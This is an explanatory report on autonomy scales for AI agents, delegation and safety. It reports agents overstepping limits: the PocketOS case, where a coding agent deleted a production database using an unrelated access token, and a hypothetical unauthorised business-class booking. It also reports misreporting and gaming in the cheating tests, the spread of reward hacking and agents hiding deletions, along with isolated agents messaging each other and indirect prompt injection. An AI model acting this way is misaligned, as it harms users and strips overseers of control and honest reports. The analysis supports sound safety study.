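# Ethical values in the design of AI agents with different degrees of autonomy: safety, responsibility, privacy and human agency

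## What an AI agent is and how its autonomy is graded

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model, usually a large language model, to plan a task and carry it out through tools. A tool is any function the model can call to look something up or change something outside the conversation, such as running code, sending a message or paying a bill. For example, an agent can buy a plane ticket for its user, while a chatbot can recommend a flight but leaves the user to buy it.

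Researchers have never agreed on one definition of an AI agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the confusion back to the 1970s and compares two current company definitions. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes them as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". OpenAI's definition is about how little the customer has to do, and Anthropic's is about what controls the program. The two main scales for grading agents differ in the same way. Older definitions are looser. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven of them, starting with one from a 1995 textbook that counts anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, which would include a thermostat.

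*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful working threshold for what counts as an agent. It documents 30 widely used products, each of which had to be able to change things on a computer and reliably make at least three tool calls on its own from a general request. The index also notes that words like "choose", when applied to an agent, are shorthand for computation and don't imply intentions or consciousness.

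Four values are at stake in the design of such systems. Safety means that what an agent does harms neither its user nor anyone else. Responsibility means that some person or organisation answers for the agent's actions, whether by taking the blame, explaining what happened or paying for the damage. Privacy means that information flows according to the norms of the setting it came from, so that a doctor's email does not end up in a message to a hotel. Human agency is a person's capacity to shape their own life by deciding and acting on their own values. (Computer scientists often write of a machine's "agency" too, meaning what it can affect through its tools, permissions and data. "Reach" is a less confusing word for that.)

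### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. Their five levels are named for the user's role: operator (L1), collaborator (L2), consultant (L3), approver (L4) and observer (L5). The user is whoever makes the initial request, and can be another AI agent. Staufer's group, which included Feng, applied the scale to all 30 products in their index, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses it to sort companies' in-house agents by risk.

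For example, an airline might cancel a traveller's Thursday flight to Lisbon, where the traveller has a client meeting on Friday morning. The traveller's agent can read and send email, edit the calendar and charge a payment card. The traveller's role changes with the agent's level of autonomy, but the model and its permissions stay the same.

At L1 the traveller plans the work, dealing with the flights first, then the hotel, then the client. The agent does one task at a time on request, such as summarising the airline's email, listing Thursday evening's departures or booking the 18:40. It may suggest a connection through Madrid, but it does not book one without approval, and it leaves matters of preference to the traveller, such as whether a dawn departure is worth the saving. Because the agent stops after each command, the traveller sees every step and has hardly anything to interrupt.

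An L2 agent drafts a plan and the traveller revises it, perhaps removing the hotel booking to make it by phone. The two then work in parallel. Feng and colleagues require that, at this level, both can see the progress made and hand control to each other. If the agent starts comparing fares for the wrong Friday, the traveller can take over the search.

At L3, the agent plans and does most of the work, but consults the traveller about things only the traveller knows, such as whether Thursday's dinner is fixed or only Friday's meeting is. The traveller can read and comment on the agent's running notes, pause it, and have it redo an earlier step. Feng and colleagues allow that an L3 agent may not let the traveller take control or edit its output directly, in which case the traveller has to ask the agent to make every correction.

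At L4, the traveller mostly approves or refuses the agent's requests. Before the work starts, they list the actions that need approval, such as any payment or message to the client. The agent displays its plan for information only, picks a flight, and asks to charge the card. An L3 agent would have asked what the traveller wanted from a flight. If the traveller refuses, the agent looks for another option. Otherwise it contacts them only when it is stuck, for instance at a login page. Calendar changes are not on the list, so it may move three meetings without asking. At this level, Feng and colleagues require approval requests and conditions that trigger them, but not a pause button. They also leave open how an agent can reliably recognise a consequential action that nobody thought to list, which is a large gap because L4 oversight depends so much on the list.

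At L5 the agent rebooks the trip, pays, moves the meeting and writes to the client. If the fare sells out halfway through, it tries another route without consulting the traveller. The traveller can follow all this in an activity log but cannot even ask for an aisle seat. The only remaining control is an emergency switch, which shuts off all the agent's activity but cannot recall an email already sent. Feng and colleagues suspect that the risks of L5 outweigh the benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for sealed test environments and for material so complex that a user's corrections would make the result worse.

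Two documents can both describe an agent as L5 and mean quite different arrangements. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) adapts the scale for public administration, and its L5 observer "monitors and can intervene". A supervisor who can intervene halfway through a case has much more power than one who can only switch the agent off.

A single product can also operate at several levels. Staufer and colleagues place ChatGPT Agent anywhere from L2 to L4. HubSpot's Breeze agents, which businesses configure for their own workflows, are at L1 to L3 while someone is setting them up and at L5 once they run on automatic triggers. The level depends on how the product is configured and which task it is doing. This can surprise users of chat products, because the same window handles both idle questions and purchases, and they may not realize which requests will trigger real actions.

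The five roles also leave out people other than the user. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of what workers need from AI, points out that the person using an agent is not always the one who chose its level or who bears the consequences. The traveller's employer may have fixed the agent at L4, and the client, who receives its emails, has no role on the scale.

### How much of the program the model controls

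*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) bases its scale of autonomy on the program instead of the user. In ordinary software, a programmer fixes the program's flow (what happens and in what order) in advance. The scale, adapted from one by Roucher and colleagues, measures how much of that flow the model determines.

| Step | What the model controls | What people still control | In the rebooking task |
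|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing in the flow | Everything | The program displays the model's summary of the airline's email |
| Router | Which ready-made path the program takes | How each path works | The model sorts the email under "rebook" or "refund" |
| Tool call | How a function runs, including the choice of tool and its inputs | What functions the program performs | The model fills in the dates for a fare search |
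| Multi-step agent | Which function runs next, when and how, and whether to go on | What functions exist | The model searches, compares and books until the trip is complete |
| Fully autonomous agent | The code itself, which it writes and runs | Nothing | The model finds no tool for a small airline's website, so it writes a program to book there and runs it |

The jump to the last row is bigger than the others. In the earlier rows, developers control what code the agent can use and can block all contact with third parties, for example. An agent that writes its own code can open a breach that no developer foresaw. Mitchell and colleagues give this as one of their reasons for not building such agents.

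The two scales can rate the same ordinary product differently. Staufer and colleagues' index includes three command-line coding agents that ask for confirmation before they edit a file or run a command. Because these agents write and run new code, they belong in the last row of the table, full autonomy. By user role they are L4 at most, and an agent that needs approval before every action is close to L1. Other products show the opposite mismatch. Six in the index let businesses deploy agents that start when an email arrives or a database changes, and then run with nobody involved. If such an agent only picks from functions that a developer supplied, it is a multi-step agent, one row short of full autonomy, but by user role it can be L5.

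Mitchell and colleagues might dispute the first case. Their text, unlike their table, describes a fully autonomous agent as one that writes and runs code "beyond predefined constraints", and a confirmation prompt is arguably a constraint. That reading better fits their main concern, which is code that could override human control. But it also makes an agent's level depend partly on the user, when the scale was supposed to be about the program.

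It seems best to treat the scales as measuring different things, so an agent can be reassuring on one and alarming on the other. The user's role shows whether anyone can review a step before it takes effect. Control of the code shows whether anyone could have known the possible steps beforehand.

### Autonomy, capability and reach

Feng and colleagues distinguish an agent's autonomy from its reach, which they call "agency", and illustrate the difference with two examples. One agent can use only a calculator, but it runs in the background all day, working through large volumes of sums without supervision, so it has high autonomy and very little reach. Another has many tools but keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback, so it has wide reach and low autonomy.

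Safin and Balta grade reach on a separate five-level scale. At the first level, the agent can only reason about text it is given. The second level adds safe local tools, such as a program that checks a form for missing fields, and the third adds read-only access to outside sources. The fourth adds changes that are easy to undo, and the fifth adds changes that are hard to undo. For the traveller's agent, searching fares is level three, saving a draft email is level four, and buying a non-refundable ticket is level five. They stress that whether an action can be undone does not depend on who authorised it, so buying the ticket is still level five if the traveller approves the purchase.

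Two scales can describe combinations that a single scale would hide. In one of Safin and Balta's examples, an agent scans new legislation around the clock and posts briefings to an internal dashboard. It runs almost entirely on its own but cannot alter any official record. In another, an agent can update a database or send a formal notice, but only when a human operator triggers that step.

Capability, meaning how well an agent performs its tasks, is also separate from autonomy. A highly capable agent may still have to consult its user before every action, while a mediocre one may run alone on a simple, well-defined task. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) bases a governance scheme on this distinction. Its "Allowed Autonomy Level" records how much an organisation is willing to be accountable for, regardless of what the agent can technically do. The paper predicts that most real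 applications will stay within the lowest three of the scheme's five levels, where agents at most carry out multi-step tasks under human supervision.

Autonomy is therefore a design decision. Safin and Balta accept that the two dimensions are distinct by definition but argue that they are linked in practice. In their view, the less often a person can catch an agent's mistakes, the less the agent can safely be given access to, at least until the model is reliable enough to work without that check.

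The test that Feng and colleagues propose for measuring autonomy also depends on capability. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches a chosen success rate on all of them, it counts as L5. If it falls short, a standby user gives approvals in the next round, then answers questions, and becomes more involved each round until the agent passes. The kind of help it needed determines its level. The test works well for a competent agent designed to consult the user, but badly for an incompetent one designed to run alone. The incompetent agent fails the first round and so does not count as L5, even though anyone who deployed it as designed would be in the observer's position, with a log and an off-switch. A test of the design alone would have to record what the agent does without asking, however well it does it.

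### Older scales of automation

The idea of grading machines this way dates from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which studied how people operate underwater vehicles and mechanical arms from a distance. Its ten levels run from a human who does everything to a machine that does the entire job without direction. The standard levels of driving automation, familiar to carmakers and regulators, descend from this idea, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have adapted them for AI agents, with levels from no autonomy to full autonomy. Autonomy is only one of their four dimensions of an agent. The others are efficacy (roughly, its power to change its surroundings), the complexity of its goals and its generality. Comparing these scales takes some care. Staufer and colleagues equate L2 with what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call "intermediate" autonomy, where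 the system does most tasks alone but depends on a person for critical decisions.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) took a different approach in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They split a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting) and graded the automation of each one separately. For example, the rebooking agent's designers could let it collect and rank every fare unasked, leave the choice of flight entirely to the traveller, and then have it book and pay with no further questions. No single number from one to five describes that design well, because it is close to full automation at every stage except deciding, where there is almost none. Some current products also vary autonomy by step. Four of the browser agents that Staufer and colleagues examined ask for approval only at high-risk steps, such as logging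 in or paying.

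## What people gain by delegating, and how much autonomy they now give agents

Delegating means giving an agent a task and some of the decisions within it. People mostly delegate to save time, but the benefit depends on the agent's level of autonomy. An L1 agent speeds up individual steps, while an L5 agent can do work that nobody would otherwise have done.

### What each level adds

At L1 the agent helps on request. The traveller who has lost the Thursday flight to Lisbon still plans everything, but no longer has to read the airline's terms or fill in the booking form. Feng and colleagues consider this level well suited to learners, who need to do the work themselves to acquire the skill, and to experts in high-stakes jobs, who can't risk an agent's unprompted mistakes, especially where there could be legal consequences.

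At L2, the person and the agent can work at the same time, so the agent can search for flights while the traveller phones the hotel. The agent can also take on jobs with many steps. But it may be busy when the traveller wants it, and Feng and colleagues expect more back-and-forth at this level than at any other. They see L2 as useful when an agent is unreliable at part of a job, or when a person would rather do part of it. For example, someone learning Portuguese might write to the client themselves and leave the fares to the agent.

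At L3 and L4, users mainly save attention. They can do something else while the agent works, or run several agents at once. In October 2026, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). This would be exhausting at L1, where every agent stops after each command. People outside the laboratories also delegate long tasks. In a sample of individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 25.6% had delegated at least one task estimated to take a person more than eight hours, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026). A model made the estimates, and the sample included only people who let OpenAI train on their requests. An L3 agent saves somewhat less attention than an L4 agent because its user has to stay within reach to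 answer questions.

L5 makes sense for work at a speed or scale that no person can follow. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) groups nearly a million tool calls by type of action. Among the most autonomous groups were health checks on computer systems, monitoring of email for urgent business messages, and cryptocurrency trading. Waiting for approval would defeat the purpose of all three. For example, an alert at 3 a.m. is useless if no one approves it until 9. The first two groups were also low-risk, with average scores of 1.1 and 1.7 out of 10.

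Delegation saves some disabled people much more time and effort than it saves other users. Someone who types with an eye tracker may need half an hour for a booking form that takes others five minutes, and each confirmation prompt adds to the effort. One request to an L4 agent could replace most of that work, and the person would not have to ask a relative or carer to make the booking. But disabled users don't always need a more autonomous agent. A blind user can't check a screenshot that an agent shows for approval, and a spoken summary would help more than removing the approval step.

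Machines can spare people dangerous work without much autonomy. The underwater arms that Sheridan and Verplank studied kept their operators out of the water even when a person steered every movement. Autonomy becomes useful when the connection is slow or fails, because the machine then has to continue on its own. In Anthropic's sample, one group of calls involved moving containers of sodium metal and other reactive chemicals around laboratories. The group's average autonomy score was only 2.9 out of 10, which suggests that people gave fairly explicit instructions, although some of these calls may have come from simulations.

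Human intervention can also make the result worse. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. Both carried an automatic collision-avoidance system, which directed one crew to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller, who did not know this, told the first crew to descend, and they obeyed. If both crews had followed the automatic instructions, the aircraft would have moved apart. A person who has less information than the machine and only seconds to act can easily do harm by overruling it. This supports Feng and colleagues' exception for material too complex for a user to correct, but only for the part of a task where those conditions hold, which at Überlingen was one manoeuvre on a route the pilots otherwise flew themselves.

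### How much agents can do alone

People gain little by delegating a job to an agent that can't finish it. The Remote Labor Index tests whether agents can complete real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis. It contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the score is the share of projects in which the agent's version is at least as good. Scale AI, which built the index with the Center for AI Safety, says the median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and cost $200.

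When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. By about June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, as the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* records. (Better supporting software around the models accounts for some of that rise.)

Whether delegation saves time depends on how often the agent succeeds and how long its work takes to check. Suppose a job would take a person *T* hours, the agent succeeds with probability *p*, and checking the result takes *c* hours. If the person has to redo every failure from scratch, delegation saves *pT* − *c* hours on average. For the index's median project of 11.5 hours, with an hour of checking, an agent with a 2.5% success rate wastes about 43 minutes per project, and one with a 15.8% success rate saves about 49 minutes. Delegation breaks even at a success rate of roughly 9%, which the best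 agents passed only in 2026. However, a client without a professional's version to compare against might need much longer than an hour to check the work, and the formula leaves out errors that the check misses.

OpenAI has published similar estimates for its own researchers' work. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, with no human intervention, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35% over the same period. Some of the improvement may come from researchers having learned what to delegate, since the mix of tasks also changed.

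Success rates also vary widely around the average. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. A researcher could reasonably leave the first job to an L4 or L5 agent and work through the second with an L2 agent, even if both agents use the same model.

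Agents succeed at many more long tasks when people help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months, counting only tasks whose outcome the company could establish. An organisation that moved all such work to L5 would risk much of that success. Researchers also kept most of the high-level planning, which made up a minimal share of the agents' output.

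### How much autonomy people give agents

Anthropic analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026 to find out what people do in practice. Some came from its coding agent, Claude Code, where it could follow whole sessions. Others came from its public API, which other companies use to build products on Claude. The API sample of 998,481 tool calls covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic could only examine each call separately and couldn't group them into tasks. Claude classified the data because privacy constraints prevented staff from inspecting it themselves.

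In Claude Code, a turn lasts from the moment Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile (the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. Because the rise was smooth, without jumps when new models came out, Anthropic infers that users were also becoming more trusting and more ambitious. The 99.9th percentile then fell somewhat from mid-January, while the number of users doubled. Duration is only a rough measure of autonomy, since a faster model does the same work in less time.

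Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but users can turn on automatic approval for everything. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversaw the agent, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving every step. This resembles the role of the observer in Safin and Balta's version of L5, who can intervene halfway through.

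This is plausible, but the interruption figures only weakly support it. People who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing, so they have little need to interrupt. Switching to automatic approval would therefore raise interruptions somewhat even if people paid no more attention than before. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and people who distrust the agent probably stop using it long before their 750th session. The 9% rate also doesn't measure whether users stepped in at the right moments.

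Users' most common reason for interrupting Claude, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Claude also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks its questions outnumbered human interruptions. Much of the oversight in Claude Code therefore depends on the model recognising when it needs help.

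In the API sample, 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A human appeared to be involved in 73% of calls, which is an upper bound because Claude sometimes detected a human where there was none. Human involvement was 87% on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Only 0.8% of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible.

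The 0.8% understates how many tasks include an irreversible action, because Anthropic counted individual tool calls. An agent may make dozens of searches and edits before it sends one message, and each of them counts as much as the message. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a run of 125 tool calls would contain one. The share of tasks that include one must be higher than 0.8%, but data on single tool calls can't show how much higher.

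Anthropic's follow-up, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026 and classifies who made each meaningful decision. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do and what counts as done), and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions (such as which files to change). Each instruction led to about ten actions, or about 16 when Claude also made most of the planning decisions.

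People who knew the subject got more from delegation. Apparent novices reached verified success, with evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users with intermediate or higher expertise. The gap remained when Anthropic compared sessions of similar kind and value. Experts also set off more than twice as many agent actions per instruction as novices. An agent's apparent ability to work alone may therefore come partly from the quality of the instructions.

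Both sets of Claude Code figures cover only interactive sessions. They exclude agents that run in the background with no one at the keyboard, which account for a substantial share of activity and come closest to L5.

Software work accounted for nearly half of the API calls, but the share differs between services. Writing code made up only about 17% of use on the agent service of Arena, a San Francisco startup, according to The Star's *What are AI agents actually doing?* (2026). Office use is catching up. OpenAI's *How enterprises put AI to work* reports that the number of weekly Codex users has grown 108-fold in legal work since February, compared with fivefold in engineering, though the legal figure probably reflects a very small starting number.

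Programmers can test an agent's work before release and restore an earlier version if it fails, so they risk relatively little by approving its actions automatically. A lawyer may need nearly as long to check a contract as to write it. Evidence from programming therefore can't show how quickly lawyers, nurses or accountants will come to trust agents, whether they would be wise to, or how often agents in those fields take irreversible actions. For an agent whose main job is to send letters and payments, the share of irreversible actions would surely exceed 0.8%.

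### Who gains and who bears the errors

These studies measure what delegation does for the person or company using the agent. Other people can be worse off, even when nothing goes wrong. Suppose the traveller's L4 agent moves three meetings without asking, which saves the traveller ten minutes. If nine colleagues each spend two minutes rearranging their day, the group loses eight minutes overall, even though the agent has worked perfectly from the traveller's point of view.

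Errors can also harm people other than those who benefit from the agent. A company that lets an agent answer its customers saves on wages, while a customer who receives a wrong answer may miss a deadline or lose a refund. The company chooses the level of autonomy, and the customer may not even know that an agent is involved. Approval requests don't fully solve this, because they go to the user, who has less reason to check an agent's email carefully than the person it could harm. Strangers have even less say. Some agents in Anthropic's API sample deploy changes to live web applications, where a mistake could affect any visitor.

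Delegation can also benefit people who never use the agent. At OpenAI, several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them to work on other improvements. But researchers there also complained about "AI slop", which someone has to read and sort out.

Delegating work to agents may also harm job seekers. Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, estimated how exposed US public companies are to AI agents from how their share prices moved with agent use across the economy. Companies with one standard deviation more exposure had 2.11% lower growth in job postings over the next six months. The difference was concentrated in non-senior jobs, with no statistically significant effect on senior ones. Share prices measure exposure only indirectly, and a correlation can't prove that agents replaced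 anyone. But if agents are the cause, delegating saves senior employees time while making it harder for other people to find a first job.

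## Safety: how harm grows with unreviewed steps and wider reach

The expected harm from an agent's task is roughly the sum of *e* × *u* × *d* over all its steps, where *e* is the probability that a step goes wrong, *u* is the probability that nobody then corrects the error in time, and *d* is the damage the error does if uncorrected.

Autonomy mostly raises *u* and the number of steps, because fewer people look at each step and the agent can take more steps when it doesn't have to wait for anyone. Reach raises *d*, since an agent with a payment card can do more damage than one with a calculator. Irreversible actions raise *u*, because noticing the mistake afterwards no longer helps. The error rate *e* depends on the model and the task, and sometimes on the people who intervene, as at Überlingen.

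### Routes to harm

Small errors do damage when they spread to later steps. Suppose the traveller's agent takes the client's address from an old email, and the client has since moved across the river. The agent picks a hotel near the old office, times the taxi for the wrong route and sends the client a confirmation with the wrong address. At L1 and L2 the traveller sees each piece of work and would probably spot the problem. At L3 the traveller is less likely to catch it, because the agent checks with them only when something is unclear, and the old address looks fine. At L4 the traveller sees the address only if it appears in an approval request.

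An agent can also run the right command on the wrong target. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reported that an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups saved only part of the data. An L3 agent's questions offer little protection against such mistakes, because an agent that wrongly thinks an action is harmless has no reason to ask about it. An L4 list can work better, because a rule like "ask before deleting anything" applies even when the deletion looks safe to the agent. But the agent usually writes the description in the request, so someone asked to approve "clear the test database" will say yes unless they can see from another source which database the command will delete. At L5, no one can check the command before it runs.

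An agent oversteps when it takes an action it has no permission for, even if it understands the action. For example, if economy seats sell out, the traveller's agent might log in to the employer's corporate account and book business class. An L1 agent stops after each command, so it cannot get far before the traveller notices. At L4, the traveller reviews only actions on the approval list, and oversteps tend to be actions nobody thought to list. Written prohibitions help only partly. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) found that explicit warnings cut 22 models' cheating on security exercises from 33.0% to 8.5%, but increased it for four of the models.

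Agents read emails, web pages and documents written by strangers, and these can contain hostile instructions. A language model cannot reliably separate its user's instructions from the text it is reading, so an attacker can plant instructions that the agent then follows. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. An L1 user chooses what the agent reads and sees the result before anything else happens. This check starts to fail at L2, where the agent may be reading one thing while the user works on another. An L4 user can still refuse a suspicious payment, but the approval request doesn't show the text that prompted it.

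Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the security startup's tests on AI models, covers this kind of attack. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant, while attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded 94.3% of the time within 15 attempts. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of about 17% on each would produce that figure, so an attacker who can keep trying doesn't need good odds on any one attempt.

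Finally, steps that are harmless alone can cause harm together. The traveller's agent might reasonably ask to buy a non-refundable ticket before the last seats sell. An hour later, it might ask to message the client offering to meet next week instead, which is also reasonable given how late the flight lands. If the traveller approves both, they have paid for a trip with no meeting. At L1 and L2, the traveller makes or revises the plan and can see how the steps fit together, and an L3 user can at least follow the agent's notes. At L4, the user's approval fails as a check even if they read every request carefully, because the requests arrive one at a time. The formula above also leaves out this harm because it adds up the damage step by step.

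### How errors compound

If each step of a task independently succeeds with probability *p*, all *n* steps succeed with probability *pⁿ*. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes 100 steps without an error about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it does so about 90% of the time. This is the usual argument against long unsupervised runs, and it explains why an agent can look nearly perfect in a short demonstration and still fail at most long jobs.

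*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) cites tracking by METR, a research group that tests AI models, which suggests that the length of task agents can complete with 50% reliability keeps doubling. This popular measure of progress calls for caution because 50% reliability is too low for tasks such as paying bills. In the same simple model, a task that an agent completes 99% of the time has to be about 69 times shorter than one it completes half the time. An agent that completes eight-hour tasks half the time would reach 99% only on tasks of about seven minutes.

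However, the model assumes that one error ruins the task, but agents often notice and fix their own errors. For example, a coding agent runs a test, sees it fail and rewrites the code. Suppose an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong but fixes nine out of ten of those errors. Only 0.1% of its steps then leave an uncorrected error, so it completes 100 steps successfully about 90% of the time.

An agent can repair an error only if the error produces a visible sign, such as a failed test, and the agent can undo the step. Using an outdated address produces no such sign. Agents can probably undo most steps, since Anthropic found that only 0.8% of their actions were irreversible. But many of the steps that matter most can't be undone, and an agent's skill at repairing its own code may not help it recall an email.

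Assuming that errors are independent can mislead even more. An agent might perform 99 tasks perfectly and get every step of the hundredth wrong because it misread the instructions at the start. It also gets 99% of its steps right, but it succeeds at 99% of its tasks, not the 37% that independent errors would predict. Clustered errors make failures rarer but more severe. A user who has watched dozens of flawless runs may be poorly prepared for one in which every step is wrong.

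OpenAI's figures for its own researchers suggest that real failures cluster to some extent. If errors accumulated steadily, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, so the 46% rate on two-to-four-hour tasks would fall to about 21% on tasks twice as long. The estimated rate was 35%. An agent probably fails at some tasks whatever their length, and handles others well enough that extra hours add little risk. It's also possible that researchers hand over long tasks only when they expect them to go well.

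Failures can also spread between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents worked in teams with a shared record of submissions, and could either do a task properly or cheat to pass an automated check. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated as well. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

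Having agents work in pairs offers less protection when one agent's failure makes the other's more likely. Two agents that each fail on 5% of tasks would both fail on about one task in 400 if their failures were independent, but could both fail on nearly one in 20 if their failures were closely linked. Keeping agents apart would help, but developers have to enforce the separation. In July 2026, according to Faisal, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to stay isolated during a security test exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board.

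### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental firms. On Friday 24 April 2026 (the date given in AI Incident Database's *Railway API*), a coding agent deleted the company's live production database, which customers depended on.

The company's founder, Crane, described the deletion about 30 hours later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. The deletion required an access token, which the agent found in a file unrelated to the task.

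PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains through Railway, its hosting provider. According to Crane, Railway did not offer narrower permissions for its tokens, so a token made for domains could also delete a production volume, and PocketOS got no warning of this when it created the token. The agent sent a single request, and Railway's system deleted the volume in nine seconds without asking for confirmation. Because Railway stored a volume's backups inside the volume, the backups were deleted too.

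On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had a record of them. PocketOS restored a backup from three months earlier, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer firms had no accounts in the restored database, but the payment system kept billing them.

Railway later recovered the data. Abdelwahab, writing on Railway's blog, confirms that the company had the customer running again "with all their data". News reports based on Crane's post, such as 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, describe the loss of three months of reservations, which was how things stood when Crane wrote. The two companies broadly agree on the mechanics. Abdelwahab adds that Railway's system treated the request like any other with a valid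 token, and that the agent bypassed newer safeguards by using an older route into the system. (Who deserves the blame is a matter for the discussion of responsibility.)

Crane also published what the post calls the agent's confession, in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. This is weak evidence about why the agent acted as it did, because a language model asked to explain itself will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. One of the rules the agent quoted banned destructive commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code, unless the user explicitly requested them. But the agent deleted the volume through a web request, so the rule, read literally, would not have covered the deletion. An L4 approval list can have the same kind of gap.

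Autonomy, reach and irreversibility each contributed to the loss, and changing any one of them could have prevented most of it.

With less autonomy, the agent would have stopped at the credential mismatch, and someone at PocketOS could have supplied the right credential. Asking a person to approve the deletion would have been a weaker safeguard. The agent wrote in its confession that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If so, its request might well have repeated that mistake, and the reviewer would have had to recognise the volume from an identification code to catch the error.

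The agent's attempt would have failed if it had less reach. If the token had only allowed it to manage domains, Railway's system would have rejected the request, even with nobody watching.

If the deletion had been reversible, PocketOS could have undone it that afternoon. Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo deletions made through its dashboard, but deletions made through its programming interface took effect at once. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to those deletions too. Backups stored elsewhere would also have helped. The data was eventually recovered, but too late to help a rental clerk on Saturday morning, which shows that reversibility depends on time as well as technology.

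Of these three changes, only reducing autonomy relies on a person making the right decision at the right moment. An L5 agent with a token limited to domains would have been safer here than an L4 agent that could find the unrestricted token. Autonomy still matters because some jobs require an agent to have the power to delete things. But if an agent doesn't need a permission, removing it protects people more reliably than having someone monitor its use.

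### How often agents overstep

The PocketOS case shows how a loss can happen, but not how often agents overstep. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention, and 25 of them involved both overreach and some form of deception. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the project Reward Hacking in the Wild, covers 3,607 user reports, mostly about agents doing more than people asked or otherwise not doing what they wanted. About 17% describe destructive actions. The project rates 79% of the reports as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm.

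Neither collection can give an incident rate, because nobody knows how many tasks went without incident. The user reports are also unverified, and a language model sorted them. People are more likely to post about a deleted database than about a small annoyance, which would make agents look worse than they are. However, companies may keep their most embarrassing losses private, which would make agents look better than they are.

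Controlled tests provide the missing total. Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios that gave an agent an ordinary task and some opportunity to cheat, for instance by tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary. In one scenario that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A user who checked only the free space would have thought the agent had succeeded.

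| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

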